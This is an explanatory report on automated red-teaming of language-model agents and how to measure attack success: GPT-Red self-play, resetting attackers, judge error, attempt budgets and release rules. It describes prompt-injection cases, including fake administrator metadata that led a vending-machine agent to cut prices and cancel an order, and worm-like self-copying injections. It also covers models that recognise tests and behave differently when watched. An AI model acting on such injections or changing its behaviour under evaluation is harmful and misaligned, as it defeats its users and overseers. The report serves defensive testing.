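### Training against several defenders

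In OpenAI's early experiments, GPT-Red's predecessors trained against a single defender and often settled on a narrow class of attacks, which researchers call mode collapse. Training encourages this because repeating a method that works earns more reward than looking for another. Attackers were more prone to mode collapse when the defender did not learn, and they did well against that defender but worse against others.

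OpenAI's solution was to use many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack. No single method beats them all, so the attacker has to probe each one for its own weakness. To test this, OpenAI trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, then replayed the attacks found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests the attacker had tailored them to individual defenders.

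When an attack tailored to one version of a model fails on the next, testers should let the attacker model adapt it before concluding that the weakness is gone.

An attacker model can also lose earlier skills as it learns new ones. OpenAI checked for this by saving copies of the attacker and defender throughout one self-play run and testing them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every saved defender, including the old ones, so the attacker had kept its earlier skills, at least in this run.

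Within such a run, the attack success rate rises when the attacker finds a new method and dips when the defender learns to resist it. Attacks that imitated the defender's reasoning appeared only after simple attempts to override the instructions. A platform that stopped training its attacker after the first dip would have missed this stronger method.

### GPT-Red on unfamiliar tasks

To test whether GPT-Red could attack scenarios it had not trained on, OpenAI gave it ten new tasks in which it had to make a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini leak private data. GPT-Red could choose which task to work on next and use what it learned on one task in others. An ordinary copy of GPT-5.5 attempted the same tasks with the same tools, and each attacker made three separate runs.

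GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red continued to break harder ones and had more successes for the same number of tokens. Both attackers could use notes to carry lessons forward, so the difference probably comes from GPT-Red's training. The comparison covered only ten tasks and three runs, so it is hard to say how large the advantage would be elsewhere. GPT-Red also outperformed the human entries when OpenAI recreated the 2025 prompt-injection competition.

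In a more realistic test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first tried attacks on a simulation, then used the best one on the real agent. The attack message included fake metadata that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and canceled another customer's order.

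### Training on weak attacks and testing on strong ones

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and needed a test that didn't just repeat the training material. It ran each attack several times against a defender, ranked the attacks by success rate, and used the weaker half for training and the stronger half for the test. A random split could have put near-copies of the same attack in both halves.

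For example, if six attacks had success rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 45%, 60% and 90%, GPT-5.6 would train on the first three and be tested on the last three. This is harder than a random split because the test attacks are all stronger than the training attacks. But weak and strong attacks can share a mechanism. For instance, both sets might include attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, with a clumsy imitation in the training set and a convincing one in the test set. A good score would then show that the model can resist better versions of familiar attacks, but not necessarily unfamiliar ones.

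OpenAI therefore also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and excluded agentic coding entirely from GPT-5.6's robustness training. The model had to apply what it had learned to new tasks and, in coding, to a new domain.

The results depend heavily on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's fresh attacks in the competition scenarios | under 4% |
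| Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | 4.1% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | under 23% |
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks | 11% to just under 50% |

The lowest figure comes from OpenAI's announcement. The figure for the strongest attacks comes from MIT Technology Review, which also reports that more than 90% of those attacks worked on GPT-5. The last row may overstate the danger a little, because OpenAI warns that wrong labels and ambiguous cases can make a perfect score impossible. Still, the first and last rows give very different impressions of the model.

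The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that the stronger injections succeed about 3.8% of the time and that, even at this rate, successes accumulate over hundreds of attempts.

GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model of four months earlier. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not achieve these results by refusing legitimate requests.

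The gain since GPT-5.1 can't all be attributed to GPT-Red, because the two models differ in many other ways. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had also supplied attacks for the models in between. A smaller experiment provides better evidence of cause and effect. OpenAI trained similar defenders against three kinds of attacker: one with fixed weights, one with fixed weights that could query the defender, and one that learned through self-play. The defender trained through self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

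OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training in attacks with images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks. MIT Technology Review likewise reports that GPT-Red is not very good at back-and-forth conversations. This is a serious gap for the shop, because one of its main worries is a customer who makes a string of friendly requests. A low failure rate against GPT-Red would be weak evidence that the agent could handle such a customer.

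### Resetting the attacker

GPT-Red's training avoids mode collapse by varying the defenders. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) instead tries removing each weakness once the attacker has found it, then starting again with a fresh attacker.

Their attacker learns to write requests that produce harmful answers. It tries to maximize

average harm score − β × distance from the original model

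The harm score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is harmful. The second term keeps the attacker's writing close to that of an ordinary language model so that it doesn't drift into gibberish, and β controls the strength of this term. With a fixed target, attackers of this kind tended to find one easy topic and keep to it. For example, one wrote several versions of a request for somebody's home address.

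Yun and colleagues therefore interrupt the training at regular intervals. They train the target to refuse the successful requests found so far, which makes those requests nearly useless to the attacker. They then return the attacker to its original weights and erase its record of recent attempts, so it has to look for the weaknesses that remain. They save the successful requests from every round in a separate dataset and use them all to train the final target. Diversity rose with each round and leveled off after the fifth.

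The team compared this with the best earlier method, which used the same kind of attacker without the interruptions. They trained one target on each method's attacks, then attacked each target with the other method. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the target trained on the older method's attacks, while the older method succeeded 0.07% of the time against the target trained on Active Attacks. Yun and colleagues describe this as an improvement of more than 400 times, but that ratio compares two attackers on two different targets. The 31.28% rate is more informative because it measures how often the new attacks still worked after training on the older ones.

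The interruptions added only 78 minutes, or about 6%, to the 22.5 hours of training. The attacker had just 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the targets were small open models from 2024, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. But a fairly small team could use the method.

As with AutoRISE, comparing vectors overstated how varied the requests were. Some older methods scored well even though their requests fell into only a few categories of harm, so Yun and colleagues added a measure based on harm categories.

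In Active Attacks, Yun and colleagues discard the attacker and keep its attacks, while in GPT-Red, OpenAI keeps improving a single attacker. Corso and Kochenderfer's results offer some support for starting fresh, since simulated adversaries that continued from earlier training often ended up performing worse than new ones. OpenAI's saved copies suggest that a large model facing varied opponents can avoid this. *CoER* takes a middle course, training each side against both old and current opponents and then using saved attackers to find remaining weaknesses.

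### When the same attacker trains and tests a model

A model that has trained against one attacker may have learned mainly to resist that attacker. Suppose there are five ways to trick the shop's agent, each of which works half the time, and the attacker uses only three of them. Engineers train the agent on its attacks until those three work only 2% of the time. The attacker's success rate is then 2%, but the average across all five methods is

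(3 × 2% + 2 × 50%) / 5 = 21.2%

More tests with the same attacker would not reveal the other two methods unless it learned to use them.

Google DeepMind reported this limit in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). It used four automated attack methods and trained Gemini 2.5 to resist the kind of attack those methods produced. In one comparison, the success rate of old attacks fell from 92% to 18%, but new attacks adapted to the defended system still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

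Google DeepMind's researchers also acknowledge that they used the same attack methods for training and evaluation. Even their adaptive tests may therefore overstate how safe the trained model is against an unfamiliar method. Their answer is defense in depth, surrounding the model with other protections so that one successful injection isn't enough to cause harm. GPT-5.6's failure rate of under 4% against fresh attacks can't be compared with the 94.6% figure, because the attackers, scenarios and numbers of tries all differ.

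OpenAI addresses this partly with its held-out material and partly by planning to keep training new attackers. OpenAI expects that training against more robust models will help each new attacker find weaknesses that the current one misses. It also continues to use human and outside red teamers, layered safeguards and live monitoring.

The held-out tests are stronger than Google DeepMind's in one respect, because they include attacks written by people, taken from the 2025 competition and an online game called Tensor Trust. But those attacks were fixed, and the attacks that adapted to GPT-5.6 came from GPT-Red. None of the tests in OpenAI's paper used an attacker that was both unfamiliar to the model and free to adapt.

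*AutoDojo* (2026) shows why a second attacker is useful. It tested defenses for an agent running on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, using its own search method and two attackers trained by reinforcement learning. With their full published amount of training, the two trained attackers improved against nearly every defense, one of them substantially, but the search method still did best against eight of the defenses. A low success rate for one trained attacker may therefore mean that it needs more training, or that another method would work better.

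The shop's engineers could apply this cheaply by using one attacker's successes to improve the agent and reserving a second attacker, built on a different company's model, for testing.

A second attacker won't help if it has the same incomplete list of goals as the first, because training rewards an attacker only for the harms on the list. In June 2026, OpenAI added to GPT-Red-style training the goal of making the target repeat the injection where others could read it. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that the attackers then found injections that spread like a computer worm. In the simplest case, an agent that read an infected email copied the injection into its reply, where it could affect the next agent.

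The attacker and target in that case both ran on GPT-5.4 mini. In another test, with GPT-5.5 as both attacker and target, the attacker found a version that spread through the messaging service Slack. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) notes that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. OpenAI now includes self-copying among the goals it uses to train future models. The shop's attacker gets rewards only for refunds, addresses and parcels, so its training would not encourage it to look for an injection that spreads from one customer's order to the next.

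## Comparing results when both the model and the tests change

Suppose the online shop's ASR falls from 7% on release 8 of its agent to 3% on release 9. The agent may have become safer, but three other changes could produce the same fall. The attacker may have become weaker, for instance because its provider updated the underlying model and the new version refuses to write some attacks. The suite may have gone stale, with most of its attacks targeting weaknesses the engineers have already fixed. Or the shop may have switched to a judge that misses more failures. A stale suite alone can make an agent look much safer than it is. In CAISI's hijacking exercise, new attacks succeeded far more often than old ones against the same agent.

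*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. Both rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, so a rate for single tries can't be compared with a rate for a hundred tries. Each rate must also be a valid measurement of that quantity, and this condition fails if the judge makes more mistakes on one version than on the other.

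### Anchor, fresh and held-out tests

The shop can separate the explanations with three kinds of test. One is the anchor set, a fixed collection of test cases run on every release. The regression suite can't serve as the anchor set because it grows with each new failure. The shop should draw its anchor cases from every part of its grid of risks and attack styles. Using only attacks that worked on release 8 would favor release 9, as with any replay of past successes.

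OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Both models faced the same set, so a difference in test difficulty can't explain the gap. The gap could still overstate the improvement if Astra's training included similar attacks.

Even an anchor set sometimes needs replacing. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on a set of jailbreaks called StrongReject, it removed the examples that all its models handled safely, because the full set had become too easy. Filtering this way makes differences easier to see, but it also raises the failure rate. If 24 of 400 cases fail and the shop drops 200 that always pass, the rate doubles from 6% to 12% even though the agent hasn't changed. The shop should run the old and new anchor sets on the same release before it retires the old one.

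In a fresh adaptive attack, the attacker writes new attacks for the current release and revises them during the test. The shop should decide beforehand how many tries each case gets, how many model calls are allowed and what the attacker can see. This test shows whether an attacker who adapts to the agent can still break it, but its results are hard to compare across releases. *GuardVal* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) generates jailbreaks to suit each target and warns that two models' scores may differ only because one faced harder tests.

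A new attack that fails is also weaker evidence than one that succeeds. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches a model's possible responses to a prompt for harmful ones. Finding one proves the weakness exists, but a search that finds none rules out only the responses it covered.

The held-out set contains cases that the people who train or tune the agent never see, such as the strong GPT-Red attacks that OpenAI kept out of GPT-5.6's training. If the agent does much better on the anchor set than on held-out cases of similar difficulty, the engineers have probably fitted it to the anchor set.

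### Old and new attackers on old and new targets

To tell a safer agent from a weaker attacker, the shop can run its old attacker and its new one against both releases. These results are invented:

| Attacker | Release 8 | Release 9 after a general fix | Release 9 after a narrow fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| New | 20% | 11% | 19% |

After the general fix, both attackers do worse on release 9, so the agent has become safer. The new attacker also beats the old one on both releases, so the attacker has become stronger. If the shop had run only the old attacker on release 8 and only the new one on release 9, it would have seen 12% and then 11%, and missed both changes.

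After the narrow fix, the old attacker almost never succeeds, but the new one succeeds nearly as often as before. The engineers have probably taught the agent to resist the old attacker's usual methods. A team that kept using the old attacker would report that the attack success rate fell from 12% to 2%.

Every combination of model and test version needs the same goals, judge and budget, and the attacker should write new attacks for each release. An attacker with a memory must also start each run from the same saved copy of that memory. Otherwise, what it learns from release 8 helps it attack release 9.

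A newly trained attacker can also be weak by chance. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), three training runs in the same round produced attackers whose first attack succeeded on 42%, 4% and 35% of the test behaviors. If the shop tested with the second attacker, it would wrongly conclude its agent had become very robust. Before relying on a retrained attacker, the shop should test it on an old release with known weaknesses.

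### A paired test on the anchor set

Suppose the anchor set has 400 cases, of which 24 fail on release 8 and 36 on release 9. The failure rate has risen by 3 percentage points, from 6% to 9%. If the shop treats the two runs as separate samples, the standard error of the rise is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 400 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 400) ≈ 1.86 points

The 95% interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 1.86, or about −0.6 to 6.6 points. It includes zero, so the shop might attribute the rise to chance.

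But this calculation ignores the fact that both releases faced the same cases. Matching the results case by case gives much more information:

| | Passes on release 9 | Fails on release 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on release 8** | 360 | 16 |
| **Fails on release 8** | 4 | 20 |

The result changed in only 20 cases: the update fixed 4 and broke 16. If the update had made no real difference, each change would have been equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. An exact sign test adds up the number of ways to get 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 heads in 20 tosses, then doubles the total to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction:

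p = 2 × (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.012

A split this uneven would happen by chance about 1.2% of the time. The paired 95% interval for the rise is about 0.8 to 5.2 points.

The sign test assumes that the changed cases are independent. If 13 of the 16 new failures use the same hidden-instruction trick, they are good evidence of one new weakness but not of a general decline. The shop should therefore also count how many attack patterns got better or worse. With 20 releases a month and a threshold of p = 0.05, chance alone would cause a false alarm, a "significant" rise in failures, about once every two months.

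Someone should read the cases whose results changed before interpreting them. For example, GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on the filtered StrongReject set. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the automated grader and the rest to an apparent regression on requests for illicit help.

### The effect of the attempt budget

If an attack has a 2% chance of working on each independent try, its chance of working at least once in 100 tries is

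1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The shop could therefore raise its reported ASR from 2% to 87% just by allowing more tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in published research on Llama 2, a model from 2023. One paper reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method, which could choose the best of 392 responses to each request, and 31% for an older method, which had only one response. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a very high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% with about the same number of tries and a different judge. A new attacker should therefore count as an improvement only if it beats plain repetition.

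The 87% figure assumes that all cases are equally vulnerable, which is rarely true. Suppose a fifth of the cases have a 10% chance of failing on each try and the rest never fail. The average is still 2%, but after 100 tries only about 20% of the cases will have failed. The general formula is

ASR after N tries = 1 − average of (1 − p)ᴺ

where p is each case's own chance of failing on one try. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a method called SABER, which assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution. It can use 100 samples, for example, to predict the ASR after 1,000. This saves money, but a short run contains little information about cases that fail only once in several hundred tries, so the prediction depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

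The model's sampling settings matter for the same reason. In Chouldechova and colleagues' tests, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at most temperatures, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more of the requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working, which was often enough for at least one of the 49 tries to succeed.

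Tries also affect each other. An adaptive attacker can learn from a refusal, which makes its next try more likely to work, or it can keep repeating an approach that fails. In real use, the shop may block a customer after several suspicious messages. Measuring the ASR directly at, say, 1, 10 and 100 tries is therefore better than calculating the ASR at 10 and 100 from the ASR at 1.

### Correcting for judge error

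A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless outcomes that it correctly passes. Together they determine the rate that the shop observes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and reports a failure rate of 6%. Solving for the true rate gives

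true rate = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87 ≈ 3.4%

Nearly half of the reported failures are therefore false, because almost all the outcomes are harmless.

The estimated true rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. It would be 1.2% at 95% specificity and 5.6% at 99%. If the shop adopted a judge with 94% specificity and the agent stayed the same, the observed rate would rise from 6% to 8.9%, almost the same rise as in the anchor-set example.

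The shop should therefore keep the judge fixed. If the judge has to change, the shop should run the old and new versions on the same stored transcripts. Gong and colleagues warn that revising a judge with outputs it selected earlier can reinforce its blind spots. To estimate sensitivity as well as specificity, people need to read a random sample of the trials the judge passed, not just those it flagged.

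A single correction may not suit both releases, because one release's answers may be harder for the judge to mark. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail 50% of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and attack method.

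False positives also accumulate over repeated tries. With a 3% false-positive rate and independent errors, an agent that never fails would have a 95% chance of at least one recorded failure in 100 tries.

Schwinn and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They had people label 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. One attack, best-of-N, retries a prompt with small random changes, up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

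The four automated judges tested in the paper were, on average, only slightly better than chance at separating harmful responses from harmless ones. However, people labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, so the sample left out the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or about 22%, though the paper swaps the percentages printed beside the counts. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the same wrong answer. It worked better to collect several flagged responses to each request before counting a success.

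Judges can also miss most real failures. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 responses to eight judge models, and the share they marked as complying with a harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small judges caused much of the spread by marking harmful answers as evasive, often because the attack had disguised them as fiction or history. Without those three, the range was still 12.2% to 24.8%.

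On another 900 responses, one of the small judges labeled none as compliant but still agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time, because most responses were clear refusals. Overall agreement is therefore a poor check. Bin Safi recommends printing how often each judge uses each label, which takes no extra work and would have revealed this problem immediately.

Other audits are more reassuring. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people marked 136 of 300 responses as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150, although similar totals can hide disagreements about individual responses. *ATTCK-R* (2026) estimates from 300 human-labeled conversations that its judge has a false-positive rate of about 12% and a false-negative rate of about 15%. It puts the resulting error in the ASR at about ±2.5 percentage points. By the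 formula above, the error is that small only if the true ASR is between roughly 35% and 54%, where the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. For a robust agent with a true ASR of 5%, the measured ASR would be almost 16%.

The shop avoids most of these problems for refunds because a program checks the refund log, much as DTap checks the state of its simulated services. The shop needs the correction mainly for harms that a judge model has to recognize in text.

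### Overfitting to the suite

A test set becomes less reliable each time engineers use its results to decide what to change. Suppose they write 20 versions of the agent's instructions, each with a true failure rate of 6%, and run all of them on the same 400 cases. If the results are independent, the best version will fail only about 4% of the time, by luck. When the engineers choose that version and report its score, they will seem to have made the agent safer.

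In practice the effect is often smaller. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that models trained on the same benchmark tend to make very similar predictions, so their scores differ less by luck. The 20 versions of the shop's agent would probably also fail on many of the same cases.

Many attempts can still produce a false winner. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), researchers submitted thousands of random rules for switching between two language models, then used the scores to combine the rules by majority vote. In some trials, the combination ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. Few engineers would do this by hand, but a platform that automatically adjusts an agent after every run could do something similar by accident.

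Training on the suite causes a more direct kind of overfitting. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on four families of attack and tested it on those families and others:

| Attack family | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text, used in training | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| Injected sentences, not used in training | 33.4% | 3.4% |
| Unicode tricks and flooding, not used in training | 25.4% | 20.2% |

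The training carried over well to similar attacks but hardly at all to the last group. If the held-out set had contained only injected sentences, the fix would have looked nearly complete.

Some defenses work against attack families they weren't trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that the researchers trained repeatedly, leaving out a different attack family each time. On average, it caught 99.98% of attacks from the missing family. But all four families were ways to make a model reveal its system prompt, so they may have had a lot in common. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that another detector had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, but a score of zero on 200 unseen examples from a jailbreak benchmark.

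The shop should therefore hold out whole attack patterns, including some very different from those its engineers work on. Attacks from outside the company can help. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety filter at the security company Sangfor that learns from its own traffic. Sangfor tested the filter on six test sets based on that traffic, and on three from published jailbreak research to check that the improvement wasn't limited to its own data.

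Engineers should see only total scores from the held-out set. Once they have read a case to fix the failure it exposed, that case should move to the regression suite and a new one should replace it in the held-out set.

### Models that recognize tests

Keeping test cases secret doesn't stop a model from detecting that it is being tested. If it then behaves more carefully, its ASR in the test will be lower than in real use. A new version that is better at detecting tests could look safer than its predecessor without being any safer for customers.

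Recent models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models' AUROC scores were between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and the newest model in each closed family did best. This shows that the models can recognize tests when asked, but it doesn't show that they think about it unprompted or change their behavior.

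Searching a model's reasoning for mentions of a test isn't a reliable way to check whether it recognizes one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

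Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code slightly differently in tests than in real use. When they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, a 7-point difference in its behavior remained. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65 points.

Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test makes models act more safely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Aranguri and Bloom in which thoughts about being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and work by Schoen and colleagues in which such thoughts reduced covert actions. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The two groups of episodes may have differed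 in other ways, and the researchers found no consistent effect on outcomes.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave less safely. In one *SayDo* episode, a model suspected a test, decided that it was probably supposed to finish the task, and carried out the hazardous instruction. Similarly, *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability than when it thought the user was testing its limits.

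When an experiment suppresses test awareness inside a model, some of the apparent effect may be damage to the model's ability to refuse. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suppressed 5,000 neurons linked to mentions of testing in the open model QwQ-32B. The model then refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it would not have mentioned a test. The missing mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, while about half of the drop came from the neurons' direct role in refusal.

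It is unclear how much test recognition distorts any particular ASR, but the shop can make its tests harder to recognize. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that a plausible task matters more than a realistic scenario. An ordinary complaint about a late parcel may therefore disguise a test better than an elaborate fake website.

The shop could also mix test transcripts with real customer conversations, with personal details removed, and ask a model to pick out the tests. All the transcripts should come from the same release, because Li and colleagues found that the writing style of different models affects the answers. If the model can easily identify the tests, the shop should be more suspicious of a low ASR. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and advises readers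 to consider its results alongside its findings on test awareness.

### A release rule based on severity and rate

A release rule based only on the ASR ignores how much damage each failure does, as does a fixed success threshold for new attacks. If version A gives away a $20 voucher in 36 of 400 cases, while version B fails only 10 times but once sends out the whole customer list, B is the version to block even though its ASR is lower.

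*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) reviews proposals to read the ASR together with the severity of the failures and the diversity of the successful attacks. The shop could do this with a rule such as the following, which it should write down before seeing any results:

| Severity | Example | Block the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Sends out the customer list | Any attack succeeds and a person confirms the harm |
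| Serious | Reveals one customer's address | An old failure returns, or the upper 95% limit on the ASR for any attack style is above 1% |
| Minor | Gives an undeserved $20 voucher | The paired test shows a rise and the expected cost exceeds a set budget |

The critical rule applies to the anchor set, the fresh attack and the held-out set. A confirmed critical failure counts even if the attack doesn't work again, because one success is enough to cause the damage. For serious harms, the shop needs about 300 independent tries without a success to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%. If the held-out failure rate is far above the anchor rate, the shop should hold the release even when no other rule blocks it.

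The limits apply to each attack style separately because failure rates can differ widely between styles, as GPT-5.6's did between direct and indirect prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that OpenAI's failure rates for the model don't measure the probability of a real breach. That probability also depends on how often people attack and which other safeguards are in place.

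For the worst harms, even a perfect test result may not be enough. If none of 400 independent attacks obtains the customer list, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. The shop estimates that a leak would cost $500,000, so the expected loss could be up to $3,750 per attack. The shop would do better to remove the agent's access to the full list than to rely on the test result.

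## How automated platforms compare with human red teamers

Three studies have compared automated attackers with people, and their results seem to conflict. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), people and an automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) found the opposite in a set of hacking challenges, where automated approaches had a 69.5% success rate and manual ones 47.6%. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a wider gap in favor of automation, with its red-teaming model GPT-Red succeeding in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

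The studies differ in what they mean by people, automation and success:

| Study | Automated side | Human side | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | One run of a search program per scenario | Everyone in a prize competition, pooled | Breaking the scenario at least once |
| Mulla and colleagues | Users who ran scripts for at least part of a challenge | Users who typed all their messages | Solving the challenge eventually |
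| OpenAI | GPT-Red, which could try attacks on the target first | Attacks from an earlier competition | Described as a share of scenarios |

### A crowd against one search

Nasr and colleagues mainly tested whether published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections work. They attacked 12 defenses, including special instructions, extra training, filter models and hidden checks. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. One defense, Spotlighting, marks the trusted text in a prompt so that the model pays more attention to it. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, while the team's search succeeded more than 95%.

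These figures show how much better adaptive attacks are than fixed ones, but the results depended partly on people. For each defense, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Their knowledge of the defenses also helped, as it did with MELON, a defense that runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of this design and 95% of the time once the team provided one.

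The team compared the search with people by running an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write and revise its attacks, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The team treated the participants as a single attacker, so one person's success counted as a success for the whole group.

Pooling makes a crowd look very strong. If 300 people each have a 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one of them does is

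1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The search ran only once on each scenario. Its results varied a lot from run to run, so a few more runs would probably have raised its 69%. Extra queries within a run would have helped less, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

Individual results were much closer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. Even this comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. They also lost points for long attacks, so some of their effort went into shortening attacks that already worked.

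Still, competitors broke all 29 scenarios, while the search missed about nine. A platform that relied on one run of this search would have wrongly passed those nine. Most of the misses may have been on the stronger targets. In the team's wider tests, the search succeeded more than 80% of the time against most combinations of model and defense, but only 47% to 81% of the time when the model was GPT-5 Mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the search's attacks, dates from 2025, and a current model might do better.

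### Scripts against typing

Mulla and colleagues studied Crucible, a website where people try to make protected language models reveal a secret or break some other rule. Their data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025, so the results are dated. The researchers work at Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and develops automated red-teaming software.

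Users ran the scripts that produced the automated attacks, so a person chose the target and the general approach in both groups. The study therefore compares people who used scripts with people who didn't.

Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the study's 30 challenges, so its higher overall success rate is not explained by scripts being used on easier challenges, although some of the per-challenge rates come from only a handful of users. A more serious problem with the comparison is that users chose their own method. People who can write an attack script are probably more skilled than average, and they have already decided to put some work into the challenge.

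The researchers' labeling method adds to this problem. They had to infer who was using a script, and their first rules counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who lost interest after three messages would therefore be counted as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. At the site-wide success rate of about 2% per attempt, eight independent tries would succeed at least once about 15% of the time and 472 tries would almost always do so, so the number of attempts alone could explain much of automation's lead.

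When people succeeded by hand, they were usually faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated solutions. Mulla and colleagues attribute this to human intuition, but they also point out that people don't write scripts for challenges they can solve in a few minutes. In one of their examples, a script sent 614 messages to a chatbot with a database before a slightly misspelled name got past the chatbot's rule. In another, a person extracted a chatbot's secret in 12 messages by presenting the secret as the answer to a riddle.

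The researchers recommend combining human ideas with automated repetition. Their data don't clearly support this, because users who mixed the two on a challenge succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for users who relied entirely on scripts. However, people may have switched methods mainly when the first one had failed, which would make the mixture look worse than it is. The firmest conclusion is that a script helps someone who already has an idea for an attack. Crucible provides little evidence about what a platform can do without a person to supply the idea.

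### GPT-Red against stored human attacks

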